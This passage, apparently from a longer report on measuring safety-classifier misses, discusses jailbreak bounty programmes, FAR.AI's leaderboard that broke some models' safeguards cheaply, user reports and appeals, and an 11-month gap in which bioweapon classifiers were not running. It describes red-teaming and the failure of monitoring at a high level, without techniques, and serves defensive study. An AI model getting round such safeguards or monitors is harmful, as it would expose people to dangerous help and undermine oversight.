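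Unlike these programmes, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares developers by testing four leading models under identical conditions. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between two companies' bounty records. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though this shows only that they withstood the effort FAR.AI put into the attack.

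Counts of findings are also hard to compare because some jailbreaks lead to minor misbehaviour while others lead to a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic notes that developers have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed a framework for discussion. It also opened a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### User reports, appeals and incident reviews

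Users report some misses for free. If one report in ten is right and three reviewers check each report at 3 cents apiece, a confirmed miss costs 90 cents, compared with $600 by random labelling in the opening example. ClickZ's *Google Removing More 'Bad Ads' From Platforms* reports that Google disabled more than 130 million ads in 2011 and claimed to have halved the number of bad ads it displayed. Google partly credited a faster response to flagged ads, but it had also improved its scanning and keyword monitoring, so it's unclear how much the flags contributed.

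Sculley and colleagues doubted that Google could rely on anonymous users to report bad ads, because dishonest advertisers could easily abuse such reports. Indirect signs of dissatisfaction, such as how quickly people leave a page, were too noisy for decisions about individual ads.

Pages that many people see are also more likely to be reported. If one viewer in 10,000 reports a hateful page, a page with a million views will receive about 100 reports, while a page with 100 views has a 1% chance of receiving any. An owner who retrains only on reported pages will therefore learn mostly about popular ones.

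Appeals come from people whose content the filter blocked, so they reveal false alarms, not misses. They can still help indirectly, because an owner who corrects a common kind of false alarm may be able to lower the threshold and catch more positives. This depends on competent review of each appeal, which users of Meta's automated moderation often did not get.

Incident reviews can reveal that a classifier was not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in which conversations with contractors bypassed its bioweapon classifiers. Anthropic then downgraded a safety assessment it had made in February. Neither attacking the classifiers nor labelling their output could have exposed this gap. The software fault in the prototype bounty was a similar problem, but an attacker happened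 to find it.

All three sources depend on somebody noticing a problem and having a reason to report it. A hateful page that circulates only among people who agree with it may never be reported. A person who gets instructions for a weapon has good reason to keep quiet, and if the harm comes much later, investigators may not trace it back to the conversation. Bounties give people who find such failures a reason to report them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks of systems already in use and aims to test whether the company's monitoring detects them. If a participant reports a jailbreak that the monitoring missed, Anthropic learns about a weakness in both the system and the monitoring.
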